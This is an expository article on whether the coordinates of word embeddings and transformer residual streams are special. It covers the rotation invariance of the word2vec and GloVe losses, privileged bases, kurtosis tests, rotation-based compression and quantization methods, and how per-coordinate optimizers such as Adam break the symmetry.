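# Rotation invariance of word embedding objectives and whether learned coordinates are special

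## What the coordinates of a word vector are and what would make them special

A word embedding assigns every word a vector, which is a list of d numbers (commonly between 50 and 300), so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Each number is a coordinate, also called a "dimension" or "channel" in the literature. Programs compare words by comparing whole vectors, most often through the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. It is much less clear whether a single coordinate, say number 17 of 300, means anything by itself. Rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but not the value of the loss functions that word2vec and GloVe, the two best-known training methods, minimise. Many researchers therefore treat the coordinates as arbitrary. Yet some trained embeddings, and most trained transformers (the type of network behind current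 language models), have a few coordinates that behave unlike the rest.

### Word vectors and context vectors

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram with negative sampling, the form of word2vec relevant here. The program goes through a text one centre word at a time and learns to predict the words nearby. Every word gets a word vector for its role as the centre word and a context vector for its role as a neighbour. The dot product of the centre word's word vector with another word's context vector is the score for the two words appearing together.

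Turning those scores into probabilities would require summing over the whole vocabulary, 100,000 to 10 million terms, for every prediction. Negative sampling avoids that sum by classifying each candidate word paired with "France" as either a real neighbour from the text or a random draw. For each real pair, the program draws k random words, 5 to 20 for a small corpus and as few as 2 to 5 for a large one. It then adjusts the vectors to raise the real pair's dot product and lower those of the random pairs.

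In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) first counted how often each pair of words occurs within ten words of each other, giving distant pairs less weight. They then trained the vectors so that the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, plus a bias number for each of the two words, comes close to the logarithm of the pair's count. The Stanford NLP project page explains the logarithm with the words "ice" and "steam". "Solid" occurs more often near "ice", "gas" occurs more often near "steam", "water" occurs often near both and "fashion" rarely occurs near either, so the ratio of a word's co-occurrence probabilities with "ice" and "steam" shows whether it distinguishes the two. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences, which can be represented by differences between vectors.

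With symmetric counts, GloVe's two sets of vectors play the same role and differ only because of their random starting values, so Pennington and colleagues use the sum of the two sets. Both methods produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. People still train static embeddings. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new English vectors on Wikipedia, the Gigaword news collection and part of the Dolma web corpus.

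Nobody specifies what coordinate 17 should represent in either program. It starts as a random number in each vector, and training changes it only through its contribution to dot products.

### What a rotation changes

The vectors a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3) have dot product 2·1 + 1·3 = 5. Rotating both anticlockwise by about 53 degrees, the angle with cosine 0.6 and sine 0.8, moves a point (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), so a becomes (0.4, 2.2) and b becomes (−1.8, 2.6). All four coordinates change, but the dot product is still 0.4·(−1.8) + 2.2·2.6 = −0.72 + 5.72 = 5, and the lengths and the 45-degree angle between the vectors are unchanged. If these were word vectors, someone who read the first coordinate as a scale from "small" to "large" would put both words on the large side before the rotation and on opposite sides after it.

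In d dimensions, a rotation multiplies every vector by the same orthogonal matrix Q, a matrix whose transpose is its inverse. (Reflections count as rotations here because they also preserve lengths and angles.) Other invertible linear maps do not preserve all dot products. For example, a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3) have a dot product of 5, but doubling the first coordinate of each gives (4, 1) and (2, 3), with a dot product of 11. To keep the dot product at 5 when the first coordinate of a is doubled, the first coordinate of b must be halved, which gives (4, 1) and (0.5, 3).

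A quantity is invariant under a transformation of the vectors if the transformation does not change its value. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, distinguish the function that training minimises from the score that researchers later use to judge the vectors. The training loss is invariant under every invertible linear map of the word vectors, provided the compensating map is applied to the context vectors. A score that relies on cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two word vectors) is invariant only under rotations and uniform rescaling. Applying the same rotation to all the word and context vectors therefore changes neither the loss nor the score.

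If the loss is invariant under rotation, every solution has infinitely many rotated copies with the same loss. Training may still reach some of these copies more often than others, because the result also depends on the starting vectors and the update rule. The corresponding property of a training procedure is equivariance, which means that rotating the starting vectors and training on the same data rotates the final vectors in the same way.

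Training can fail to be equivariant even when the loss is invariant. Suppose the downhill direction at some point is (5, 0), which the rotation above turns into (3, 4). Plain gradient descent steps in proportion to the downhill direction, so its step rotates too. Now suppose a rule instead moves each coordinate one unit downhill whenever its slope is not zero. It moves by (1, 0) in the original coordinates and by (1, 1) in the rotated ones, but rotating (1, 0) gives (0.6, 0.8), so after one step the two runs are no longer rotations of each other. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, and AdaGrad, which Pennington and colleagues used to train GloVe, are less crude than this rule, but they also treat coordinates separately, scaling each one's step by its own gradient history.

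If the loss is invariant under rotation, the update rule is equivariant, and the distribution of random starting values is the same in every direction, then no axis can differ systematically from any other. An invariant loss meets only the first of these conditions.

### What "privileged basis" means

The standard term for special axes, "privileged basis", comes from work on transformers at the AI company Anthropic. In a transformer, the counterpart of the word vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the running vector that the model keeps for each position in a text, equal to the initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this vector through one linear map and adds its result back through another. The vector can have hundreds of coordinates in a small model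 and tens of thousands in a large one.

A basis is a set of axes. In the 2021 paper, a basis is privileged when some aspect of the architecture makes the network's features, the properties of the input that it represents, more likely to line up with the axes. The typical cause is an activation function such as ReLU, which sets every negative coordinate to zero. ReLU leaves b = (1, 3) unchanged, but turns the rotated b, (−1.8, 2.6), into (0, 2.6). A rotation just before the ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, and in general no later rotation can undo the change. By this definition, the activations inside a transformer's MLP layers, which apply such a function, have a privileged basis. The residual stream does not, because rotating it and adjusting all the matrices that read from or write to it to match leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

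In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that word embeddings, like the residual stream, have no privileged basis, for much the same reason. Multiplying the embedding by a random invertible matrix M, and the weights that read from it by the inverse of M, gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. The paper adds that a privileged basis gives features an incentive to line up with the axes, but they often do not.

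In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) started from the finding that certain residual-stream coordinates in real models take extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They inferred that something in the model or its training breaks the symmetry. This widens the 2021 definition of a privileged basis, which covers only architecture and so excludes the effects of an optimizer. In the wider sense, a basis is privileged if the model or its training treats its axes differently from randomly chosen ones. Word embeddings need the wider sense because their architecture is little more than a dot product, so any privilege would have to come from training.

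### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The coordinates are special" can mean that the training procedure depends on the axes. The direct test is to train twice on the same data, rotating the starting vectors for the second run, and check whether the second result is a rotation of the first. If it is not, training depends on the axes, even if no coordinate in either result looks unusual.

It can also mean that large signals lie on the axes. Suppose the vectors contain one strong component of length 30, in a space of d = 1,000 coordinates. If its direction is random, it should contribute about 1/√d of its length to each coordinate (Elhage et al., 2023), which here is a little under 1. Finding the whole 30 on a single coordinate would be a clear case of axis alignment. Researchers can test for axis alignment by comparing the vectors with randomly rotated copies of themselves.

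Coordinates can also be special in the sense that single axes carry readable meaning, so that coordinate 17, for example, is high for animals and low for everything else. Establishing this requires comparing the coordinates with human judgements or labelled words, and doing the same for random directions. Word embeddings are well known for having meaningful directions. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives something like a gender direction. Such a direction usually involves many coordinates, so its existence isn't evidence that any single coordinate is meaningful.

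Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A coordinate that equaled 30 for every word would be perfectly axis-aligned but would tell a reader nothing about any particular word. Conversely, a coordinate of ordinary size could track a concept closely. Privileged coordinates can also be hard to interpret. The basis of a transformer's MLP layers is privileged by design, yet many of their neurons (coordinates in a privileged basis) respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues offer an explanation in the 2022 paper. A network can store more features than it has coordinates by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, at the cost of some interference, and then the features cannot all lie on axes. In *Softmax Linear Units*, also from 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the activation function in the MLP layers and found, in randomized and blinded checks,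 that substantially more neurons corresponded to something a person could put into words. The basis was privileged both before and after the change, so privilege alone cannot explain the difference.

If large signals appear on the axes in run after run, something in the model, its starting values or its training must distinguish those axes from other directions, but we can't tell what it is from the size of the signals.

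### Kurtosis as a test for preferred axes

One could look for axis alignment by counting coordinates above some threshold, but then the answer depends on the threshold. Elhage and colleagues preferred kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails. For the coordinates x₁, …, x_d of one vector, with mean m, it is

kurtosis = [average of (xᵢ − m)⁴] / [average of (xᵢ − m)²]²

The fourth power lets extreme coordinates dominate the numerator, and the denominator cancels the overall scale. If all the coordinates are equally far from the mean, the kurtosis is 1. If only one coordinate is nonzero, the kurtosis is about d. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. (Some authors subtract the 3 and report "excess kurtosis".) In the transformer experiments, Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector, then averaged over many tokens (words or pieces of words).

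The benchmark of 3 comes from a standard way to pick a random direction, which is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers with the same spread and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. This works because a cloud of such Gaussian points looks the same from every angle. The coordinates of a random direction therefore look like rescaled Gaussian draws. If a model has no preferred axes, each feature should point in a random direction, and a token's vector is a sum of such features, each multiplied by its strength. Sums and multiples of independent Gaussian numbers are also Gaussian, so the vector's coordinates should have a kurtosis near 3. The expected value is slightly lower for vectors with few coordinates, about 2.9 at 50 coordinates.

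Suppose a vector has 1,000 coordinates, of which one is 30 and the other 999 are plus or minus 1 in nearly equal numbers, so the mean is close enough to zero to ignore. The squares add up to 999 + 900 = 1,899, an average of about 1.9, and the fourth powers add up to 999 + 810,000 = 810,999, an average of about 811. The kurtosis is therefore 811 / 1.9², or about 225. A random rotation keeps the vector's length the same but spreads the value of 30 across all the coordinates. The new coordinates look like Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of about 1.4, the largest is typically between 4 and 5, and the kurtosis is about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in a transformer with 200 million parameters, where the kurtosis was far above 3 in the residual stream's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

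High kurtosis is good evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. Elhage and colleagues point out that the coordinates would also look Gaussian if the features lay exactly on the axes and their strengths happened to follow a Gaussian distribution. They consider this unlikely for transformers because they expect many features to be sparse (absent from most inputs).

Kurtosis within a single vector can also miss a coordinate that is only moderately large but large for every word. Suppose 299 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the last always equals 3. The kurtosis of each vector is then only about 3.1, although averaging each coordinate over the vocabulary would clearly reveal the unusual one. Measuring the kurtosis of one coordinate across all words can instead make an ordinary coordinate look special. If some words have much longer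 vectors than others, every direction in the space has heavy tails, even one chosen at random.

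## The view that the coordinates are arbitrary

The argument that the coordinates are arbitrary is based on the word2vec and GloVe losses, where the vectors appear only in dot products between a word vector and a context vector. With some adjustments, the argument also applies to the residual stream of a transformer.

### The two losses

Let vᵢ be the word vector of word i and uⱼ the context vector of word j. For a centre word i with a real neighbour j, the skip-gram objective of Mikolov and colleagues, with its sign reversed to make it a loss, is

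−log σ(vᵢ · uⱼ) − Σₙ log σ(−vᵢ · uₙ)

The sum runs over the k random words n, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a dot product into a probability. A dot product of 0 gives 0.5, and one of 3 gives about 0.95. The program draws each random word with probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, which Mikolov and colleagues found to work better than plain frequencies or equal probabilities.

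Over a whole corpus, these terms add up to a sum over pairs of words:

L = −Σᵢⱼ [ nᵢⱼ⁺ log σ(vᵢ · uⱼ) + nᵢⱼ⁻ log σ(−vᵢ · uⱼ) ]

Here nᵢⱼ⁺ counts how often word j occurs as a real neighbour of word i, and nᵢⱼ⁻ counts how often the program draws j as a random partner for i.

The GloVe loss of Pennington and colleagues is a weighted sum of squared errors:

J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (vᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

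Xᵢⱼ is the co-occurrence count of words i and j, and bᵢ and b̃ⱼ are their scalar biases. The weight f(X) equals (X/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and 1 for larger counts, so rare pairs matter less and pairs that never occur together drop out. Pennington and colleagues chose the dot product partly because it keeps the model from "mixing the vector dimensions in undesirable ways". The dot product multiplies coordinate 17 of one vector only by coordinate 17 of the other, but it adds all the products with equal weight, so nothing in the formula distinguishes coordinate 17 from the rest.

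Now take any invertible d × d matrix C. Replace every word vector vᵢ by Cvᵢ and every context vector uⱼ by C⁻ᵀuⱼ, where C⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of C. The new dot product is

(Cvᵢ) · (C⁻ᵀuⱼ)
= (Cvᵢ)ᵀ C⁻ᵀuⱼ
= vᵢᵀ Cᵀ C⁻ᵀ uⱼ
= vᵢᵀ uⱼ
= vᵢ · uⱼ

The matrices cancel because CᵀC⁻ᵀ is the transpose of C⁻¹C, which is the identity. C does not affect the other quantities in the two formulas, which are counts, weights and biases. Every term of both losses therefore keeps its value, for any corpus and at any point in training. If C is a rotation, C⁻ᵀ equals C, so both sets of vectors undergo the same rotation.

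GloVe's bias terms also make it possible to add the same vector t to every word vector without changing the loss. This changes vᵢ · uⱼ by t · uⱼ, which is the same for every word i, so subtracting t · uⱼ from the bias b̃ⱼ cancels the change. The GloVe loss therefore does not determine even the average of a coordinate over the vocabulary. If a coordinate is close to 3 for every word, another solution with the same loss has it close to 0. Skip-gram lacks this freedom because it has no bias terms.

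### Solutions that disagree about similarity

An invertible map can change which words look similar. Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification*, give the example of three words with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Multiplying these by the matrix with rows (¾, ½) and (½, ¼) turns them into (¾, ½), (½, ¼) and (⅝, ⅜). The angle between the first two vectors falls from 90 degrees to about 7 degrees.

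The compensating matrix for the context vectors has rows (−4, 8) and (8, −12). It turns the context vector (1, 0), whose dot products with the three words were 1, 0 and ½, into (−4, 8). The dot products with the changed word vectors are the same, at −3 + 4 = 1, −2 + 2 = 0 and −2.5 + 3 = ½. A program that compares words by cosine similarity would treat the first two words as unrelated in the original solution and as near-synonyms in the new one, although both solutions make exactly the same predictions about text.

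Carrington and colleagues measured the size of this mismatch. An invertible map on vectors with d coordinates has d² free entries, or 90,000 when d = 300. A rotation has one free angle for each pair of axes, or d(d − 1)/2 = 44,850. Subtracting the rotations and the one dimension of uniform scaling leaves 90,000 − 44,850 − 1 = 45,149 dimensions along which the cosine similarities can change while the loss stays the same.

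The same count follows from a standard factorisation. Every invertible matrix C is a product QR, where Q is a rotation and R is an upper triangular matrix (all zeros below the diagonal) with positive numbers on the diagonal. R has d(d + 1)/2 degrees of freedom, or 45,150 when d = 300, and one of them is the overall scale. Applying C means applying R and then rotating, so any change in the angles between word vectors comes from R alone.

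Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, consider only rotations and call two embeddings "essentially identical" if one is a rotation of the other. To measure the distance between two embeddings, they compute a table of dot products between all pairs of word vectors for each embedding, then take the square root of the summed squared differences between the tables. The distance between an embedding and its rotated copy is therefore zero, however different their coordinates. Carrington and colleagues point out that "essentially identical" here refers to how people use the vectors. The training loss can also be equal for embeddings that are far apart by Yin and Shen's measure.

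Whether rotating an embedding changes its test scores depends on how researchers compute them. In their word-similarity tests, Pennington and colleagues normalised each coordinate across the vocabulary before taking cosines. Suppose a cloud of two-dimensional word vectors is stretched along the diagonal. Its two coordinates have equal spread, so normalising them does not change its shape. After a 45-degree rotation, the long side lies along one axis, and normalising shrinks it to match the short side. The rotated embedding can therefore get different scores from the original.

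### Choosing among equally good solutions

An older method, latent semantic analysis, makes the choice among solutions explicit. It approximates a table of word counts X by a product UV, where the rows of U are the context vectors and the columns of V are the word vectors. The singular value decomposition gives the best approximation as AΣBᵀ, where A and B have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which measure the strength of each component. Any exponent α then gives a solution, with U = AΣᵅ and V = Σ¹⁻ᵅBᵀ. Researchers have tuned α because some values give better results on word tests.

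Carrington and colleagues observe that the two powers of Σ always multiply to Σ, so every α fits the counts equally well. Tuning α searches one curve in a solution set with tens of thousands of dimensions. They saw no clear reason to prefer this curve, and tested the choice by replacing the singular values with arbitrary numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 or random draws. On WordSim-353, a list of word pairs with human similarity ratings, the true singular values did not do clearly better than the arbitrary ones.

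Yin and Shen interpret the exponent differently, arguing that a larger exponent on the word vectors makes an embedding more robust to overfitting when it has too many coordinates. This is compatible with Carrington and colleagues' result that the loss can't be used to choose between exponents, because Yin and Shen study how noise in the counts changes the dot products between words, and those do depend on the exponent.

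To test how much the choice of solution could matter for trained vectors, Carrington and colleagues took published 300-coordinate embeddings and searched for the best stretching factor for each coordinate. The rank correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353 rose from 0.700 to 0.797 for word2vec and from 0.601 to 0.679 for GloVe. These figures overstate the possible gain, because the search fitted 300 numbers to the same few hundred word pairs used for scoring. Carrington and colleagues warn that practical use would require cross-validation (testing on pairs not used in the search). The experiment still shows that a comparison between two embedding methods can partly reflect which of the equally good solutions each run produced.

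### What narrows the freedom to rotations

Mu and colleagues think a good embedding method should leave only rotations free. They achieve this by adding a penalty to the skip-gram loss, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squares of all the coordinates in both word and context vectors. Rotations preserve this sum, so every rotated copy of a solution is also a solution.

Other maps raise the penalty. In the example above, the map that brings the words closer together reduces the word vectors' total sum of squares from 2.5 to about 1.66. But it also changes the context vector (1, 0) to (−4, 8), which raises its sum of squares from 1 to 80. For a fixed set of dot products, the penalty is lowest when the strength of each component is split equally between the two sets of vectors, as with α = ½ in latent semantic analysis. Mu and colleagues prove that, if both sets of vectors span all d dimensions,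 an invertible map takes one best solution to another only if it is a rotation.

Mu and colleagues tested the penalty on about 128 million words of Wikipedia text with 19,544 analogy questions, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". With λ = 250, accuracy was almost unchanged at 100 coordinates (56.4% without the penalty and 56.5% with it), but rose from 67.7% to 69.1% at 300 and from 66.2% to 68.2% at 1,000. A penalty four times as strong lowered accuracy at every size. They give one score per setting, and such scores vary between runs. In *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) trained fastText 128 times on English Wikipedia and got analogy scores between 73.7% and 74.8%. FastText is a relative of word2vec that also uses pieces of words. The gains at 300 and 1,000 coordinates exceed that spread, but the spread could differ on Mu and colleagues' smaller corpus.

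Carrington and colleagues use a constraint instead of a penalty, requiring VVᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. V has one row per coordinate, so the squares of each coordinate must sum to 1 over the vocabulary, and the products of any two different coordinates must sum to 0. An invertible map C turns VVᵀ into CVVᵀCᵀ = CCᵀ, which equals I only if C is a rotation. Imposing the constraint on published vectors raised GloVe's score on WordSim-353 from 0.601 to 0.641 but lowered word2vec's from 0.700 to 0.645, so there is no general practical reason to prefer it.

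The constraint VVᵀ = I also affects the search for unusual coordinates, because it gives every coordinate the same mean square over the vocabulary, in every rotation. A coordinate could still have heavy tails, but it could not be larger overall than the others. Whether an embedding has a coordinate of unusual size therefore depends on which solution the program outputs, even among solutions with identical loss.

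GloVe publishes the sum of each word's two vectors, which is also compatible only with rotations. An invertible map C changes the sum for word i to Cvᵢ + C⁻ᵀuᵢ. For this to equal C(vᵢ + uᵢ) whatever the context vectors are, C⁻ᵀ must equal C, which makes C a rotation. Two solutions related by any other map have the same loss, but their sums generally give different similarities. Carrington and colleagues add that the sum is not, in general, an optimal set of word vectors for the GloVe loss. They propose instead to look for the map C that makes the transformed word and context vectors equal. Such a map does not always exist, because the dot product of a word's two vectors can be negative under the loss. If the vectors were equal, it would be a squared length, which cannot be negative.

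### What removes rotation as well

To get a unique solution, Carrington and colleagues add three conditions to VVᵀ = I. The coordinates of the context vectors must be uncorrelated in the same sense, which leaves only reorderings and sign changes of the coordinates. Their sums of squares must decrease from the first coordinate to the last, which fixes the order, and the first nonzero entry of each coordinate must be positive, which fixes the signs. (If two coordinates had exactly equal sums of squares, one could still rotate them into each other.) Coordinate 17 is then defined as the seventeenth strongest component of the fitted dot products, but this definition comes from an ordering convention and does not guarantee that the component corresponds to any concept.

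An L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, also removes rotation invariance. This sum is 1 for the vector (1, 0), but rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum to 1.41. The penalty favours vectors with a few large coordinates and many zeros. In general, only reordering the coordinates or changing their signs leaves it unchanged for every vector. The context vectors also need this penalty or some other limit, because otherwise training could shrink all the word vectors and enlarge the context vectors to compensate.

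Requiring all coordinates to be zero or positive also limits rotation. For example, it rules out the 53-degree rotation that turned (1, 3) into (−1.8, 2.6). But if all the word vectors lie well inside the positive region, a small rotation keeps them there, so the rule fixes the axes only when enough of the vectors lie on or near the region's edges.

Nested training, also called Matryoshka training, trains the first few coordinates to work by themselves. The program might compute the loss with the first 50 coordinates, again with the first 100, and so on up to all 300, and minimise the total. A rotation that mixes early and late coordinates changes the shorter dot products. For the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3), the dot product over the first coordinate alone is 2 before the 53-degree rotation and 0.4 · (−1.8) = −0.72 after it, while the full dot product stays 5. Rotations within the first 50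 coordinates, or within any later block, don't change the loss. The nested loss therefore makes early coordinates different from late ones, unlike the standard losses of word2vec and GloVe.

Researchers must resolve this freedom when they estimate embeddings with Bayesian methods. In *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how certain a word's vector is, given the text, so they needed a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible embedding, rather than a single best solution. With the usual Gaussian prior, which has the same effect as Mu and colleagues' squared penalty, every rotation of an embedding is exactly as probable as the original, and so is the embedding with all its signs reversed. Each word's average vector is therefore zero, however much text there is, and carries no information about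 the word.

Yrjänäinen and colleagues remove the freedom that the loss leaves by choosing d words with linearly independent context vectors and holding those vectors fixed. This fixes d² numbers, or 90,000 for vectors with 300 coordinates, which is exactly the size of that freedom. They prove that the restricted model can still produce every set of predictions that the full model can, and that no two different embeddings in it give the same predictions for every corpus. In practice, they train an ordinary embedding and then fix the last d context vectors at their trained values. Choosing different words made no difference to their results. With the freedom removed, they could average over the posterior, and the averaged embedding predicted held-out data better than the single most probable one, especially for small samples.

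This method can also make single coordinates readable. One can fix the d context vectors at any independent values, including (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. With these values, coordinate 17 of a word vector is its dot product with the context vector of the seventeenth fixed word. That dot product is the model's score for the two words appearing together. Every embedding has an equally good version with this property, but the coordinates depend on which words are fixed and in what order.

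### The same argument for the residual stream

In a transformer, the matrices that write to the residual stream play the part of the word vectors, and the matrices that read from it play the part of the context vectors. Ignoring normalisation for the moment, a layer reads the stream x through a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function φ, and adds the result back through a matrix W_out:

x → x + W_out φ(W_in x)

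Replace x by Cx, W_in by W_in C⁻¹ and W_out by C W_out. The layer now computes

Cx + C W_out φ(W_in C⁻¹Cx) = C (x + W_out φ(W_in x))

The function φ receives the same input as before, and the new stream is C times the old one. Attention layers work the same way, since they read from the stream through their query, key and value matrices and write to it through an output matrix. If the embedding matrix also absorbs C and the final output matrix absorbs C⁻¹, the network's outputs do not change. Because of this symmetry, Elhage and colleagues expected the residual stream to have no privileged basis.

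Most transformers normalise the stream before each layer uses it, which limits the choice of C. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common methods, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating afterwards. Stretching one coordinate changes the root mean square by a different factor for each vector, and no fixed matrix can compensate. RMSNorm therefore restricts C to rotations and uniform scaling, much as Mu and colleagues' penalty does for skip-gram.

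LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. Both steps depend on the axes. Subtracting the mean from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), which the 53-degree rotation turns into (1.4, 0.2). Rotating first gives (1, 3), and subtracting the mean then gives (−1, 1) instead. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the difference to the direction (1, 1, …, 1), because mean subtraction removes a vector's component along it. However, that direction makes the same angle with every axis, so mean subtraction treats all coordinates alike.

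The gains in LayerNorm and weighted versions of RMSNorm treat coordinates individually, but the next matrix can absorb them, because multiplying each coordinate by a gain and then applying a matrix is the same as applying one matrix with rescaled columns. Mean subtraction is also linear, so the matrices that write to the stream can absorb it. The stream then always has a mean of zero, and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this conversion to extend the rotation argument to networks trained with LayerNorm.

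The gains can be absorbed after training, but they may still have had an effect during training, when the optimizer adjusted each one separately. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training with a single gain for all coordinates, and the outliers remained.

### Rotating trained models

Engineers now use this symmetry to compress trained language models. *SliceGPT* describes how to rotate the residual stream so that its axes are the principal components, which are ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The rotation alone does not change the model's output. The method then deletes the coordinates that vary least, together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, which makes the model smaller but somewhat less accurate.

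*QuaRot* (2024) applies rotations to quantization, which stores weights and activations with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so one very large coordinate can leave too little precision for the others. For the earlier vector with one coordinate of 30 and 999 of plus or minus 1, fifteen evenly spaced values from −30 to 30 are about 4.3 apart, so all 999 smaller coordinates round to zero. After a random rotation, a range of −5 to 5 is typically enough. Fifteen values over that range are about 0.7 apart, so rounding preserves most of the information. Before rounding, *QuaRot* absorbs the gains into neighbouring matrices and then rotates the model. The rotation leaves the model's output unchanged apart from small numerical errors.

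Later methods choose the rotation for other purposes:

- *La RoSA* (2025) rotates activations layer by layer so that a program can set many small coordinates to zero and save computation.
- *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weight matrices easier to approximate with matrices of a simpler structure.
- *DOTResize* (2025) merges coordinates, which requires maps that are not rotations. It splits each map into a rotation and a triangular matrix, lets only the rotation pass through RMSNorm, and moves the triangular part into a neighbouring matrix.
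- *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) builds the symmetry into the architecture with an RMSNorm that has a single gain, and proves that its layers process rotated inputs correctly once their weights are rotated to match.

These methods are strong evidence that a trained transformer can compute the same function in any rotated set of axes. They are also evidence that its original axes are unusual, because a random rotation would not help *QuaRot* if the trained model's coordinates already looked randomly rotated. The methods do not show that the network can do without its large values, because a rotation spreads a large component over many coordinates without removing it.

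### Which solution training reaches

The symmetry argument does not determine which of the equally good solutions training reaches. An invertible map could make the cosine similarity of "cat" and "dog" almost anything between −1 and 1 without changing the skip-gram loss. Yet when Rettenmeier trained word2vec 128 times on reshuffled copies of English Wikipedia, the similarity was 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782 in the first three runs and 0.6837 in the last. The orientation of the vectors differed from run to run, but the angles between them stayed nearly the same, even though the loss leaves those angles free to vary in 45,149 dimensions.

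The update rule can explain much of this consistency. Suppose a plain gradient step with step size η adjusts a word vector v and a context vector u, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to their dot product. Coordinate k of v changes by −ηg·uₖ, and coordinate k of u changes by −ηg·vₖ. For small steps, the squares of both coordinates therefore change by the same amount, −2ηg·uₖvₖ. This means the sum of the squares of coordinate k over all word vectors changes by the same amount as the sum over all context vectors, and the same holds for the products of any two coordinates.

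A training run that starts from short vectors must therefore end with the two sets nearly balanced. It can't reach a solution in which a coordinate is twice as large in the word vectors and half as large in the context vectors, even though the loss would be the same. Mu and colleagues' penalty enforces the same balance, which leaves only rotations free. The calculation holds for plain gradient descent but not for AdaGrad or Adam, which scale the two changes by different factors. It also holds equally in every rotated set of axes, so it gives no reason to expect training to produce one orientation rather than another.

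## The view that the optimizer singles out the coordinates

An invariant loss is one of three conditions that together rule out preferred axes. The other two concern the optimizer and the starting values. GloVe and almost all transformers don't meet the optimizer condition, because their optimizers treat the axes differently from other directions.

### The missing premises

A short proof shows why an invariant loss, an equivariant optimizer and a rotation-invariant starting distribution are enough. Let θ stand for all the word and context vectors together, with starting value θ₀, and let Qθ be the result of applying the same rotation Q to each of them. For any small change h, an invariant loss gives L(Qθ + h) = L(θ + Qᵀh). Comparing the first-order changes on the two sides gives

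∇L(Qθ) · h = ∇L(θ) · Qᵀh = Q∇L(θ) · h

so ∇L(Qθ) = Q∇L(θ). The gradient rotates with the vectors. Now train from θ₀ and from Qθ₀ on the same data in the same order. If the second run is a rotated copy of the first at some step, its gradient is a rotated copy too, and an equivariant optimizer then takes a rotated step. The runs therefore stay related by Q until the end. Writing F(θ₀) for the final vectors, F(Qθ₀) = QF(θ₀).

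Since Qθ₀ and θ₀ have the same distribution, so do F(Qθ₀) and F(θ₀), and therefore so do QF(θ₀) and F(θ₀). For any other direction, some Q turns axis 17 into it, so the mean, variance or kurtosis along axis 17 has the same probability distribution as along that direction. A trained embedding can still have one direction with unusually large values, but that direction is no more likely to lie near an axis than near any other given direction.

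When one of the premises fails, this guarantee no longer holds, but the axes still may not stand out. Much of the disagreement about optimizers comes from assuming that losing the guarantee means the axes will stand out.

### One gradient in two sets of axes

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient g on a small part of the data and changes each parameter θₖ in proportion to its own entry gₖ:

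θₖ → θₖ − ηgₖ

The step size η is the same for every parameter. AdaGrad also keeps a running sum of squared gradients for each parameter and divides by its square root:

sₖ → sₖ + gₖ²
θₖ → θₖ − ηgₖ / √sₖ

Adam replaces the sum with a moving average, so that old gradients fade, and averages the gradient itself as well:

mₖ → β₁mₖ + (1 − β₁)gₖ
sₖ → β₂sₖ + (1 − β₂)gₖ²
θₖ → θₖ − ηm̂ₖ / (√ŝₖ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. On the first step the corrected averages are gₖ and gₖ², so Adam moves each parameter by almost exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient.

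Adam's first step therefore moves every coordinate the same distance downhill. For the gradient (3, 4), this step is along (1, 1) or (0.6, 0.8), depending on the choice of axes.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives an example in which the difference affects the model's predictions. Let a word vector and a context vector both be (1, 0), and let the loss be half the square of their dot product. Each vector's gradient is (1, 0). With η = 0.1, Adam moves both vectors to (0.9, 0), and the dot product falls from 1 to 0.81. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees first puts them at about (0.71, 0.71). Adam then subtracts 0.1 from both coordinates of each vector, and the dot product falls to about 0.74. Gradient descent gives 0.81 in both cases.

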